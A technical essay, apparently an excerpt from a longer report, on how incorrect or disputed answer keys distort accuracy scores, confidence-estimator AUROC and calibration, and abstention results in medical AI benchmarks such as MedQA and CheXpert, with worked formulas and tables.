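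For the ear infection, a sample of fluid from behind the eardrum could show whether bacteria were present, but not whether to prescribe now, because bacterial infections can also clear up without treatment. A good trial would help more. Suppose it found that for every 100 children given amoxicillin, ten more were well by day three and seven more had diarrhoea than without the drug. That would settle physicians' disagreement about the drug's effect, and a benchmark could fairly mark "amoxicillin makes no difference" as wrong.

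They could still disagree about whether to prescribe it. One family may care most about ending the pain quickly, while another may prefer to avoid a drug the child probably doesn't need. The Italian consensus also lists reduced antibiotic resistance and lower costs among the expected benefits of waiting, and neither shows up in the child's record. To get a single right answer from the trial, someone has to decide how many cases of diarrhoea one earlier recovery is worth, and how much resistance in other people should count.

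## What does an accuracy score mean when some labels are wrong or disputed?

An accuracy score is the share of answers that match the labels, so errors in the labels make it a worse measure of medical knowledge. On questions that divide physicians, a good physician may score little better than someone guessing. On MedQA, where physicians mostly agree, the leading models' scores now differ by less than the share of questions with a wrong answer key. A standard formula can correct a score for bad labels, but it requires error rates that evaluators rarely know and that differ between models.

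### Why an expert can score like a guesser

A test could have 100 questions like the one about the ear infection. On each question, 60% of physicians favour one treatment and 40% the other, and the label is the majority's choice. A physician who thinks like the rest of the profession would pick the majority's treatment about 60 times, and someone who tosses a coin would pick it about 50 times.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, turn this into a general model. If each expert sides with the majority with probability p, an independent expert's expected accuracy is also p. On N questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), and the chance of scoring at least k is

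P(score ≥ k) = the sum, for i from k to N, of C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of N. At p = 0.6, the chance of scoring 80 or more out of 100 is about 0.00002. At p = 0.9 it is 0.99. The same expert could take both tests, and only the amount of disagreement in the profession would differ.

If p varies between questions, the expected score is the average of p. In Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas, the median vote was about 18 to 7, so a typical physician scored against the majority would get roughly 70%. A model with the same score would look mediocre, even though it matched the majority as often as a typical physician would.

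### The chest X-ray test

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Five radiologists had independently recorded whether each image showed various findings, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers then scored three other radiologists and four AI models (GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini, all since superseded) against these labels.

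Where all five reference radiologists agreed, the other three matched the label 95% of the time on average. Where the five split 3–2, they matched it 63% of the time, close to the predicted 60%. The table gives the accuracy of the radiologists and Gemini 3 on two findings, an enlarged heart and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers:

| Finding | Reference radiologists in agreement | Images | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | Gap (points) |
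|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| Support devices | 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 |
| Support devices | 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 |
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 3 |
| Enlarged heart | 4 of 5 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 7 |
| Enlarged heart | 5 of 5 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 7 |

Gemini 3 was bad at spotting support devices, but a test made only of images with a 3–2 split would have hidden this. Such images can also make comparisons between models misleading. Across all the findings, the older Gemini 2.5 looked slightly better than Gemini 3 on the 3–2 images, while Gemini 3 was better on the unanimous ones.

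The enlarged-heart result is weaker than it appears in the paper. By F1, which ignores images that are normal according to both the label and the reader, Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by 0.02 overall and by 0.35 on the unanimous images. But only six of those 162 images were labelled as showing an enlarged heart, so the 0.35 gap depends on very few images, and the gap in accuracy is more reliable.

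The gaps may also narrow because images that divide radiologists are probably harder to read, and the models may really be about as good as radiologists on them. Majority labels can't distinguish this explanation from the paper's, so a narrow gap on disputed images is weak evidence for either.

This evidence comes from imaging and from an unusually well-labelled test set. Software extracted most labels in the large public chest X-ray datasets from written reports. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists checked a sample and often disagreed with the labels.

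The same arithmetic applies to any clinical question with a majority label, but the percentages differ. A guesser gets 50% on a yes-or-no finding and 25% on a question with four options. A disputed exam question can therefore still distinguish a physician from someone who knows no medicine, but not reliably from someone who rules out the two bad options and guesses between the other two.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately by level of agreement and stating how many experts and questions are in each group. They count an adjudicator's label as one more opinion, since another adjudicator might have chosen differently. This seems right for clinical benchmarks too. The ear infection question would go in a low-agreement group, where readers would know not to expect high scores.

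Grouping questions by expert agreement requires several independent answers to every question, which most exam benchmarks lack. The high-agreement group will also contain the easier questions, so a model's score on it is little evidence of how the model performs on the cases where a doctor would most want a second opinion.

### If the model is better than the majority

A model can score higher than the expected score p. Elangovan and colleagues write that at p = 0.6 the expected accuracy is 60% for both humans and machines, but this holds only for a machine that answers like a randomly chosen expert. A model that always picked the more popular treatment would score 100% on the ear infection test. It would predict physicians' votes better than any single physician could, without being any better at treating children.

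When a question has a true answer, the majority can also be wrong. Suppose each radiologist reads a set of hard images correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five is then right 68% of the time, and three kinds of reader would score as follows:

| Reader | Truly right | Score against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 60% | 54% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 68% |
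| A model that copies the majority | 68% | 100% |

The perfect model scores higher than the radiologist but far lower than the copy. A reader can't tell from the scores alone that all of the perfect model's "errors" were the panel's. Someone would have to check the cases where the model and the panel disagree against other evidence, such as a later scan or a biopsy.

How badly wrong labels hurt a perfect model also depends on the measure. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had a disease. Suppose the labels catch all 1,000 sick patients but also mark 10% of the 9,000 healthy ones as sick. A perfect model then appears to find only 1,000 of 1,900 sick patients, or 53%, while its overall accuracy is still 91%. (The paper's abstract gives the 53% for labels that wrongly mark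 5% of healthy patients, but the correct figure for those is 69%.)

### MedQA at 96.5%

Vals AI, a company that tests models, stopped running MedQA on new releases because the scores had saturated. Its final leaderboard, *MedQA* (2026), ranks OpenAI's o1 first with 96.52% and Claude Opus 4.5 tenth with 95.88%. The difference of 0.64 points is about 13 questions in a set of 2,000, and it is smaller than the margin of about 0.8 points that sampling error alone gives each score.

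The MedQA relabelling found likely wrong answer keys on 2.9% of questions and faults of some kind on 7.4%. The 2.9% is over four times the gap between first and tenth place in Vals AI's ranking. Both rates apply only approximately to Vals AI's questions, because they come from the 1,273-question test set and Vals AI drew its questions at random from MedQA.

By a rough estimate, a flawless physician would score about 97%, missing every question with a wrong answer key and perhaps half of the ambiguous ones. If the physician also had to guess on every question with missing information, the score would be about 94%. The leading models are already in this range. A score well above 97% would more likely reflect learned errors in the answer key than better medical knowledge.

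Newer models tested on the 1,273 questions are just as close together. In *From Small to Large*, the top four are within 0.71 points, or nine questions, of each other, and their confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 review 612 of the 3,076 answer keys in MedQA and three other benchmarks. In a second review, an AI tried to defend each key, and 125 questions were still flagged as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Removing them raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

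That is some reassurance about the ranking, because a question that every model misses lowers all the scores equally. But the review flagged 13% of the questions on which the four leading models disagreed, and none of the 60 it sampled from the questions all twelve models answered correctly. So the faults it found were common among the questions that decide close comparisons. The review also left out more than 1,000 questions on which the leading models agreed and only weaker models failed, so it could have missed errors in the answer key that the leading models share.

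A model that makes the same mistakes as the answer key can outrank a more accurate model. Suppose 2.9% of keys are wrong. Model A answers 97% of the other questions correctly and gives the right answer whenever the key is wrong. Model B answers 95% of the other questions correctly and matches 70% of the wrong keys. Model B then scores 94.3% and Model A scores 94.2%.

- A scores 0.971 × 97 = 94.2%, although 97.1% of its answers are right.
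- B scores 0.971 × 95 + 0.029 × 70 = 94.3%, although at most 93.1% of its answers are right.

A true lead of at least four points becomes a deficit of 0.1.

A model can reach the limit of what MedQA's labels can measure without having mastered the medicine. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that models with high scores on such exams still changed their answers when the format or the options changed slightly. When *From Small to Large* removed the options from MedQA, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 94.7% to 76.5%. Some of that drop is probably another labelling problem, because a question that asks "which of the following" may have several good answers once the list is gone, and the grader accepts only the one in the key.

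### Correcting the score

If evaluators know how often the labels are wrong, they can estimate the true accuracy. Let m be the measured accuracy and a the true one. Truly correct answers get the label "correct" with probability s, and truly incorrect ones get the label "incorrect" with probability t. The answers labelled "correct" are then a mixture of the two kinds:

m = s × a + (1 − t) × (1 − a)

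Solving for a gives

a = (m + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM graders, and the formula works the same way for answer keys.

With m = 0.92, s = 0.95 and t = 0.98, the true accuracy is 0.90 / 0.93, or 96.8%. In a test of 1,000 answers, about 968 would be right, and the labels would wrongly reject 48 of them. The next table keeps m at 92% and varies the other two:

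| | t = 0.98 | t = 0.90 | t = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.97 | 94.7% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| s = 0.95 | 96.8% | 96.5% | 93.3% |
| s = 0.93 | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| s = 0.91 | 101.1% | 101.2% | 102.4% |

For a model this accurate, s matters far more than t because there are few incorrect answers to mislabel. Changing s by two points changes the result by about two points, while lowering t from 0.98 to 0.90 barely changes it. The bottom row is impossible, so either the assumed s is too low or m came out high by chance.

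Wrong labels can raise or lower an accuracy score. If a grader accepts a fraction s of right answers and rejects a fraction t of wrong ones, Lee and colleagues show that the measured score is too high when the true accuracy is below (1 − t) / (2 − s − t), and too low when it is above. For a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, the crossover is at 75%. Such a grader also shrinks the difference between two models. If s and t are the same for both, the measured gap is s + t − 1 times the true one, so a five-point lead would appear as three points.

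In practice, experts have to estimate s and t by rechecking a sample of answers, and this adds uncertainty. With n test questions, n₁ rechecked answers that are truly correct and n₀ that are truly incorrect, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + a² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − a)² × t(1 − t)/n₀] / (s + t − 1)².

Suppose the 92% comes from 1,273 questions, and physicians recheck 200 answers marked correct and 50 marked incorrect. The corrected score is 96.8% with a margin of about 3.5 points, compared with 1.5 points for the uncorrected score. Most of the added uncertainty comes from s. Reducing its contribution to one point would require rechecking about 2,000 answers marked correct, more than the whole test contains, so relabeling the test would be easier.

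Uncertainty remains when a small sample shows no errors, so *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives s a range of plausible values even if the grader accepted every correct answer in the sample.

### When the correction fails

The formula is unreliable when s + t is close to 1. The labels then provide almost no information about whether an answer is right, and because the formula divides by a number near zero, small errors in s and t cause large errors in the result.

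A more common problem is that s and t depend on the model. Med-Gemini scored 91.1% on MedQA, where 2.9% of the keys were wrong. If we ignore the other faults and assume that the wrong keys had nothing to do with the model's own mistakes, s would be about 0.971 and t about 0.990, for a true accuracy of 93.8%. But based on the relabelling figures, the model seems to have matched between half and 70% of the wrong keys. If it matched 60%, s is about 0.987, t is only 0.82, and the true accuracy is at most 90.5%. The same score and the same number of wrong keys can therefore require an upward or downward correction.

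Chavoshi and colleagues found a similar range for X-ray labels. In one of their scenarios, a model that actually finds 80% of sick patients could appear to find from 62% to 82%, depending on whether the model and the labels are wrong about the same patients.

Labeling errors distort comparisons between models most. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but with Mistral Large as the grader, it appeared 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same s and t increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

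The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with s + t − 1 at 0.09 compared with 0.38. Estimating s and t separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Another method starts from the experts' labels for each model and uses the grader only to refine them. It put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. None of these estimates would have been a good basis for choosing between the models.

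The rechecked answers also have to resemble those in the test. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, points out that the correction gives wrong results if labelling errors cluster in harder items and the validation sample doesn't reflect this. A clinical team could make the same mistake by estimating s and t on clear exam questions and applying them to real consultations, where physicians disagree much more.

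Finally, the formula assumes that every answer is either correct or incorrect. Lee and colleagues say that they treat human judgment as the truth and assume that any disagreement has already been resolved. If the physicians who recheck the ear infection question accept only observation as correct, the corrected score still counts amoxicillin as wrong, however many answers they recheck.

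## How do bad labels distort the measured quality of a confidence estimator?

Bad labels usually make a confidence estimator look worse than it is. Random label errors pull its AUROC towards 0.5, especially for the most accurate models. These models make so few real mistakes that correct answers mislabelled as wrong can account for half of their apparent mistakes. Label errors related to the confidence scores can push the AUROC in either direction and make a worse estimator score higher than a better one.

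### How the estimators work

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models, all now superseded. Each model assigned a confidence percentage to every option in 1,965 exam questions (655 originals, each reworded twice). The percentages hardly depended on whether the answer was right. GPT-4o averaged 64% confidence when it matched the key and 59% when it didn't, and four of the weaker models were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

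A model also computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, including the letter of the option it picks. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested the letter's probability against the answer keys of medical licensing exams and reported AUROCs of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o. For longer answers, researchers multiply the token probabilities or use perplexity, which is based on their average. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* found that perplexity separated correct from incorrect diagnoses with an AUROC of only 0.67.

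Other estimators, like Med-Gemini's, measure how much several sampled answers agree. *Calibrated?* (2026) draws ten answers to each medical question, reshuffling the options every time, and divides the entropy of the chosen options by its maximum, which is 2 bits for four options. Confidence is one minus the result. If nine answers are amoxicillin and one is observation, the entropy is 0.47 bits and the confidence is 1 − 0.47/2, or 0.77. For free text, semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, so "observation" and "watch and wait" count as one answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that semantic entropy predicted models' mistakes much better than an entropy that treats every wording as different.

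A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model's answer is right. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) uses activations to detect medical hallucinations in four models, with AUROCs from about 0.77 to 0.86. The 95% interval around the best result is narrow, from 0.857 to 0.868, but it comes from resampling the test set. Every resample uses the same labels, so the interval accounts for sampling variation but not for mistakes in the labels.

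Besides AUROC, researchers often report the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of answers labelled correct. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the label, with "correct" counted as 1 and "incorrect" as 0. To test abstention, researchers drop the least confident answers and check how much accuracy improves on the rest.

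The labels can come from people with different levels of expertise. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, a medical student marked the answers and passed only the uncertain cases to two senior radiologists, so any answer the student confidently mismarked stayed wrong in the labels.

### Random errors

Let *A* be the true AUROC, *a* the share of answers labelled incorrect that are really correct, and *b* the share of answers labelled correct that are really incorrect. Suppose the label errors are random, so that mislabelled correct answers have the same distribution of confidence scores as other correct answers, and likewise for incorrect answers.

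The measured AUROC is the chance that an answer labelled correct gets a higher score than one labelled incorrect. Such a pair can be any of the following:

| The answer labelled correct is really | The answer labelled incorrect is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer labelled correct scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | (1 − b)(1 − a) | A |
| correct | correct | (1 − b)a | 0.5 |
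| incorrect | incorrect | b(1 − a) | 0.5 |
| incorrect | correct | ba | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5).

Suppose a confidence estimator has a true AUROC of 0.90 on a test of 1,000 questions, and 5% of the labels are flipped at random. If the model answered 500 questions correctly, the flips label 25 correct answers as wrong and 25 wrong answers as correct. Both *a* and *b* are then 5%, and the measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.86.

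If the model answered 950 correctly, the flips hit about 47.5 correct answers and only 2.5 incorrect ones. The group labelled incorrect now contains 95 answers, and half of them are really correct. With *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.003, the AUROC reads 0.70. The next table has the same 5% of flipped labels and the same true AUROC of 0.90 in every row:

| Really correct, of 1,000 | Labelled incorrect | Share of those really correct (a) | Measured AUROC |
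|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 5% | 0.86 |
| 800 | 230 | 17% | 0.83 |
| 900 | 140 | 32% | 0.77 |
| 950 | 95 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 980 | 68 | 72% | 0.61 |

A confidence estimator therefore looks worse as the model becomes more accurate. A developer who improved a model from 80% to 98% accuracy without changing the quality of its confidence scores would see the AUROC fall from 0.83 to 0.61, and might conclude that the scores had become worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

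Top MedQA scores are high enough for wrong answer keys to substantially distort a confidence estimator's measured AUROC. Suppose a model matches 96.5% of the keys, 2.9% of the keys are wrong, and the wrong keys are unrelated to the model's confidence. If the model answered correctly every time the key was wrong, 83% of its apparent mistakes would be correct answers, and a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.57. If it matched 60% of the wrong keys, as Med-Gemini may have done, the measured AUROC would be 0.76. In both cases, most of the shortfall from a perfect AUROC would come from the roughly 37 questions with wrong keys.

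In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), an estimator called MedConf has an AUROC on MedQA of 0.80 with Llama 3.1 but only 0.69 with GPT-4.1, presumably the more accurate model. This drop resembles the effect of label errors, but label errors alone don't explain it. Random label errors would have shrunk every estimator's lead over chance by the same factor, so a simpler estimator that asks for the model's confidence after some reasoning should have dropped from 0.64 to about 0.59, but it stayed at 0.64. GPT-4.1's remaining mistakes may be harder for MedConf to detect.

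The formula also limits how many random errors a set of labels can contain. Since the true AUROC can't exceed 1, *a* + *b* can't exceed twice the difference between 1 and the measured AUROC. GPT-4o's measured AUROC on the licensing exams was 0.87, so *a* + *b* can be at most 0.26, ignoring sampling error. If physicians rechecked those answers and found that 40% of the apparent mistakes were right, which is above this limit, the label errors could not be random with respect to the scores.

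### Does random noise matter if the ranking survives?

Two papers seem to disagree about how random label errors affect a confidence estimator's AUROC. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) says they leave it "noisy but unbiased", while *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that they bias it towards 0.5.

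Santilli and colleagues derive an equivalent formula in their appendix and state that the value moves towards 0.5. By "unbiased" they mean that random errors don't favour one estimator over another. When two estimators score the same answers against the same labels, *a* and *b* are the same for both, so the better one still scores higher on average as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues with showing a version of this result, that the scoring rule with the best AUROC on randomly corrupted labels is also the best on clean ones.

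Ielanskyi and colleagues give the size of the shift as

measured AUROC = (1 − 2p) × A + p,

where *p* is the share of flipped labels. This is the earlier formula with *a* and *b* both equal to *p*, which happens only when correct and incorrect answers are equally common. Their appendix states the assumption, but a reader who took the formula from the main text could easily miss it. With 5% of labels flipped and a true AUROC of 0.90, it gives 0.86 however accurate the model is, when the figure for a model that is right 95% of the time is 0.70.

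The same restriction applies to a result in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026). They calculate that a perfect estimator would score 0.90 if 10% of the labels were wrong, and they call noise a "quality-dependent compressor" because it lowers the best estimators' scores the most. Their calculation assumes balanced data. With the same share of wrong labels, the perfect estimator would score 0.66 for a model that is right 95% of the time.

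The ranking of estimators is reliable only if they are compared on the same answers. Suppose one estimator has a true AUROC of 0.90 on a model that is right 95% of the time, and another has 0.80 on a model that is right 80% of the time. With 5% of the labels flipped, their measured AUROCs are 0.70 and 0.74, so the weaker estimator looks better. Anyone who compares AUROCs across models or benchmarks can make this mistake.

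Random label noise shrinks the differences between estimators, which makes them harder to detect even when the estimators are scored on the same answers. For the 95% model, true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.86 become 0.70 and 0.68. With only 95 answers labelled incorrect, each figure has a margin of sampling error of about 0.05. A benchmark also has one particular set of wrong labels, not the average of many possible sets, and that set may favour one estimator by chance. Random noise is therefore harmless to rankings in a large test of a mediocre model, but much more likely to distort them in the tests that clinical developers now run.

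### Errors that follow the score

Systematic errors are a bigger problem because they need not shrink anything. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and its estimator has a true AUROC of 0.90. The key marks 50 of the correct answers wrong, and every other label is right. The result depends on which 50 they are:

| Confidence on the 50 mislabelled answers | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|
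| Same spread as on other correct answers | 0.70 |
| Same spread as on real mistakes | 0.92 |
| Higher than on every other answer | 0.45 |

The bottom row shows an extreme case of a well-informed model that is confident about recently changed guidelines when the answer key is out of date. Its estimator looks worse than random guessing. In the middle row, the estimator looks slightly better than it is because its low confidence on correct answers that are labeled wrong improves its score.

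Label errors in the other direction, where the key marks a wrong answer correct, can hide the most dangerous mistakes. Take a model with 900 correct answers, 100 incorrect ones and a true AUROC of 0.80. Suppose it shares 20 of its mistakes with the key and is as confident about them as about its correct answers. That would be about the proportion the MedQA figures suggest for Med-Gemini if it matched 60% of the wrong keys. Because the key labels these 20 mistakes correct, the "incorrect" group loses the ones that the estimator could not distinguish from correct answers, and the measured AUROC rises to 0.88.

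Labels may be more likely to accept a wrong answer, or less likely to reject a right one, when the estimator is confident. Santilli and colleagues prove that the measured AUROC is then higher than it would be with random errors at the same rate. They conclude that it will also exceed the true AUROC, which slightly overstates the result, because this happens only if the link between label errors and confidence is strong enough to outweigh the pull towards 0.5. Either way, the size of the distortion depends on the estimator, so the ranking of estimators can change.

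They then looked for such a link in practice, using eight estimators, four sets of general questions, four small models and seven ways of judging correctness, and found that answer length was the link. Multiplying token probabilities makes a long answer look doubtful, because every extra token lowers the product. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer gets 0.77 and a 20-token answer gets 0.36.

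Some correctness measures also penalise length. A common one is ROUGE-L, which counts the words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "amoxicillin" and a model answers "The doctor should prescribe amoxicillin". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its five words is in the reference, so the usual combined score is 0.33. With a typical threshold of 0.5, the answer counts as wrong. The multiplied probability is also low, so the estimator appears to have detected an error.

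The clearest evidence comes from a deliberately naive baseline that uses answer length as the confidence score. It did about as well as real estimators when word-matching measures supplied the labels, but came last when an LLM grader supplied them.

Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers to decide which labels to believe. The LLM graders agreed with these annotators best, so the researchers recommend using an LLM grader after checking it against people on the task at hand. That is reasonable for the problem they studied, but the check would not have found a wrong reference answer, because annotators had to judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference and ignore their own knowledge. On a medical exam question with an outdated key, annotators following these instructions would have confirmed the error.

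Ielanskyi and colleagues show how much freedom the choice of labels gives a developer. They counted how often each of 14 estimators and simple baselines finished in the top three across their tests, first with labels from several LLM graders and then with whichever measure of correctness suited that estimator best:

| Estimator | Top three with several LLM graders | Top three with the most favourable measure |
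|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Predictive entropy | 0% | 19% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Some of this rise comes from picking the best of several noisy results. But a developer who tries a few measures and publishes the most favorable one gets the same benefit, and readers of the paper can't tell that this happened.

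Their remedy is to compute the AUROC separately with several LLM graders and average the results. With one grader, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many differences between estimators, and using four graders roughly halved it. Averaging reduces the error from graders that are inconsistent or have biases that differ between graders, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the reference answer they all received.

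### What would play the part of length in medicine?

Neither team used clinical questions. Multiple-choice exams mostly avoid the length problem, since every answer is a single letter, but anything else that affects both the label and the confidence can do the same damage. The following are plausible candidates rather than measured effects:

| Shared cause | Effect on the label | Effect on confidence | Measured AUROC |
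|---|---|---|---|
| The guideline changed recently, and the model knows the new one | Marks a right answer wrong | High | Too low |
| The model learned the same outdated advice as the question writer | Marks a wrong answer right | High | Too high |
| The disease is rare, and its questions have more faulty keys | Marks a right answer wrong | Low | Too high |
| A long free-text answer impresses the grader as thorough | Marks a wrong answer right | Low, if token probabilities are multiplied | Too low |

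Outdated advice seems the most worrying of these, because the MedQA figures suggest that models' answers often match wrong keys. It also makes the estimator look better than it is, so people have little reason to look for it. Finding it requires rechecking some of the answers that were marked correct, ideally those the model was most confident about.

Amit and colleagues avoid bad labels by using tasks with answers that a program can compute, such as multiplying matrices. A clinical version could cover drug doses and risk scores but little else, and its ranking of confidence estimators might not hold for other medical questions. In their tests, the ranking on the computed tasks agreed much better with the ranking on a mathematics competition than with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, which is closer to a medical exam.

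### Calibration

Random errors affect calibration in a different way. Suppose an estimator gives a group of answers a confidence of 0.99, and 99% of them really are correct. If 5% of the labels are flipped, the share labelled correct is

0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941.

The estimator is perfectly calibrated, but the bad labels make it seem overconfident when its confidence is above 0.50 and too cautious when it is below. Of the answers with a confidence of 0.90, 86% are labeled correct. At 0.50 the figure is 50%, so there is no distortion, and at 0.20 it is 23%.

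A strong model gives most of its answers with high confidence, where bad labels distort measured accuracy the most. If 5% of the labels are randomly flipped, measured accuracy can't exceed 95% at any confidence level, even if every answer is right. A hospital that lets a system answer unsupervised only at confidence levels where its test accuracy is at least 96% would find no threshold that qualifies.

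Rescaling the scores to match the labels would turn 0.99 into 0.94. The estimator would then look calibrated but understate the answers' accuracy by five percentage points. This error wouldn't show up in AUROC, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers.

Purely random label errors can even reverse the ranking of two estimators by Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose one estimator gives every answer 0.99, another gives every answer 0.94, and 99% of the answers are right. On clean labels, the first has the better score (0.0099 compared with 0.0124). With 5% of the labels flipped at random, the second does (0.0555 compared with 0.0579). Such errors can't reverse the AUROC ranking on average when both estimators score the same answers.

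Ambiguous questions can make a badly calibrated estimator look good. Suppose 100 questions, like the one about the ear infection, each have two acceptable treatments, and a model picks each treatment half the time. The agreement among its samples then gives a confidence of 0.5. If the answer key accepts only one treatment per question, the model matches it about 50 times and looks perfectly calibrated, because its confidence predicts agreement with the key. If the key accepted both, all 100 answers would be right, and a confidence of 0.5 would be far too low.

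### When uncertainty points to a faulty question

Faults in a question can also affect a confidence estimator's output. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, the entropy of Med-Gemini's sampled answers tended to be higher on the MedQA questions that physicians had flagged as faulty (p = 0.033). The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference, and the comparison groups wrong answer keys, missing information and ambiguity together.

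Med-Gemini searches the web when its answers have high entropy. This makes sense if the model doesn't know a drug's side effects, but a search can't supply a photograph that the question writer left out. If two treatments are equally good, searching should leave the model just as divided between them.

It is also unclear which faults raise the entropy. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) took 539 general-knowledge questions and wrote three versions of each, one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one without the context needed to answer it. Across tests of 16 estimators on five models, several acceptable answers raised the uncertainty scores. If a model spreads its probability evenly over *N* acceptable answers, each gets only 1/*N*, and the estimators score the model as if it didn't know the answer.

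Missing context had nearly the opposite effect. The models' answers almost never included a request for clarification and consistently followed one reading of the question, so uncertainty was lower than on questions the models got wrong. The results in *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) are consistent with this for medical questions. On its benchmarks of ambiguous questions, semantic entropy was at best little better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.62, while a purpose-built probe was close to perfect.

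This makes the Med-Gemini result harder to interpret, because about half of the flagged MedQA questions had missing information and fewer than a tenth were ambiguous. Perhaps models behave differently when they have a list of options, since different readings of an incomplete question may lead to different answers. Or wrong answer keys may account for most of the difference, if the model had learned both the right answer and the question writers' answer. Comparing the entropy for each type of fault would help, although about nine ambiguous questions are too few to conclude much from.

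Disagreement among graders can expose faulty questions too. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked at the 15 TriviaQA quiz questions on which their LLM graders disagreed most and found obvious problems with most of the labels. One question asked who became Canada's prime minister "in November last year". Another asked what kodkods and caracals are, and its listed answer was "(Wild) at", presumably for "wild cat".

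This is an easy way to find questions for physicians to check. But deleting every question with high uncertainty would be a mistake because it would also remove hard questions with good answer keys. If the uncertainty came from the estimator under test, the deletions would remove its low confidence scores and change its measured quality for reasons unrelated to the labels.

Tests of abstention are especially easy to misread when uncertainty and faulty questions go together. Take the earlier model with 950 correct answers out of 1,000, of which the key marks 50 wrong. Suppose the system abstains on its 100 least confident answers, and these include 25 of the 50 real mistakes and 25 of the 50 mislabelled answers:

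| | Before abstaining | After abstaining | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the key | 90.0% | 94.4% | 4.4 |
| True accuracy | 95.0% | 97.2% | 2.2 |

Half of the apparent gain comes from withholding answers to questions where the answer key is wrong. Patients would not benefit from that half, because those answers were right. If the system passes the 100 withheld answers to a clinician, 75 would be correct, although the key marks only 50 as correct.

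For an underspecified question, the test can err the other way. If a question omits the child's temperature, the best response may be to ask for it, but a test scored against the key counts this as a lost correct answer whenever the model would have guessed the keyed option. *Why Don't You Know?* instead marks any direct answer to such a question as incorrect, even one that happens to be right. Both methods are defensible, but they reward different behaviour, so an abstention score means little unless the evaluators say which they used.

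Physicians can find out how much of an abstention gain is real by re-marking the answers marked wrong under the key, both those the system withheld and those it gave. The example has 100 such answers, which would take three physicians about seven hours each at the pace of the MedQA relabelling. This check would still miss any wrong answers that were marked correct under the key.

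## How do disputed labels affect the evaluation of graders and error detectors?

An LLM grader can agree with physicians as well as physicians agree with one another and still change a model's benchmark score by more than ten points, so this agreement can make the grader look better than it is. Error detectors can look far worse than they are because human annotators miss most of the factual errors in long medical answers. When a detector finds the errors they missed, it seems to be raising false alarms.

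### Checking a grader against physicians

Researchers usually compare a grader's agreement with physicians to the agreement between two physicians, since no grader can match physicians who contradict each other.

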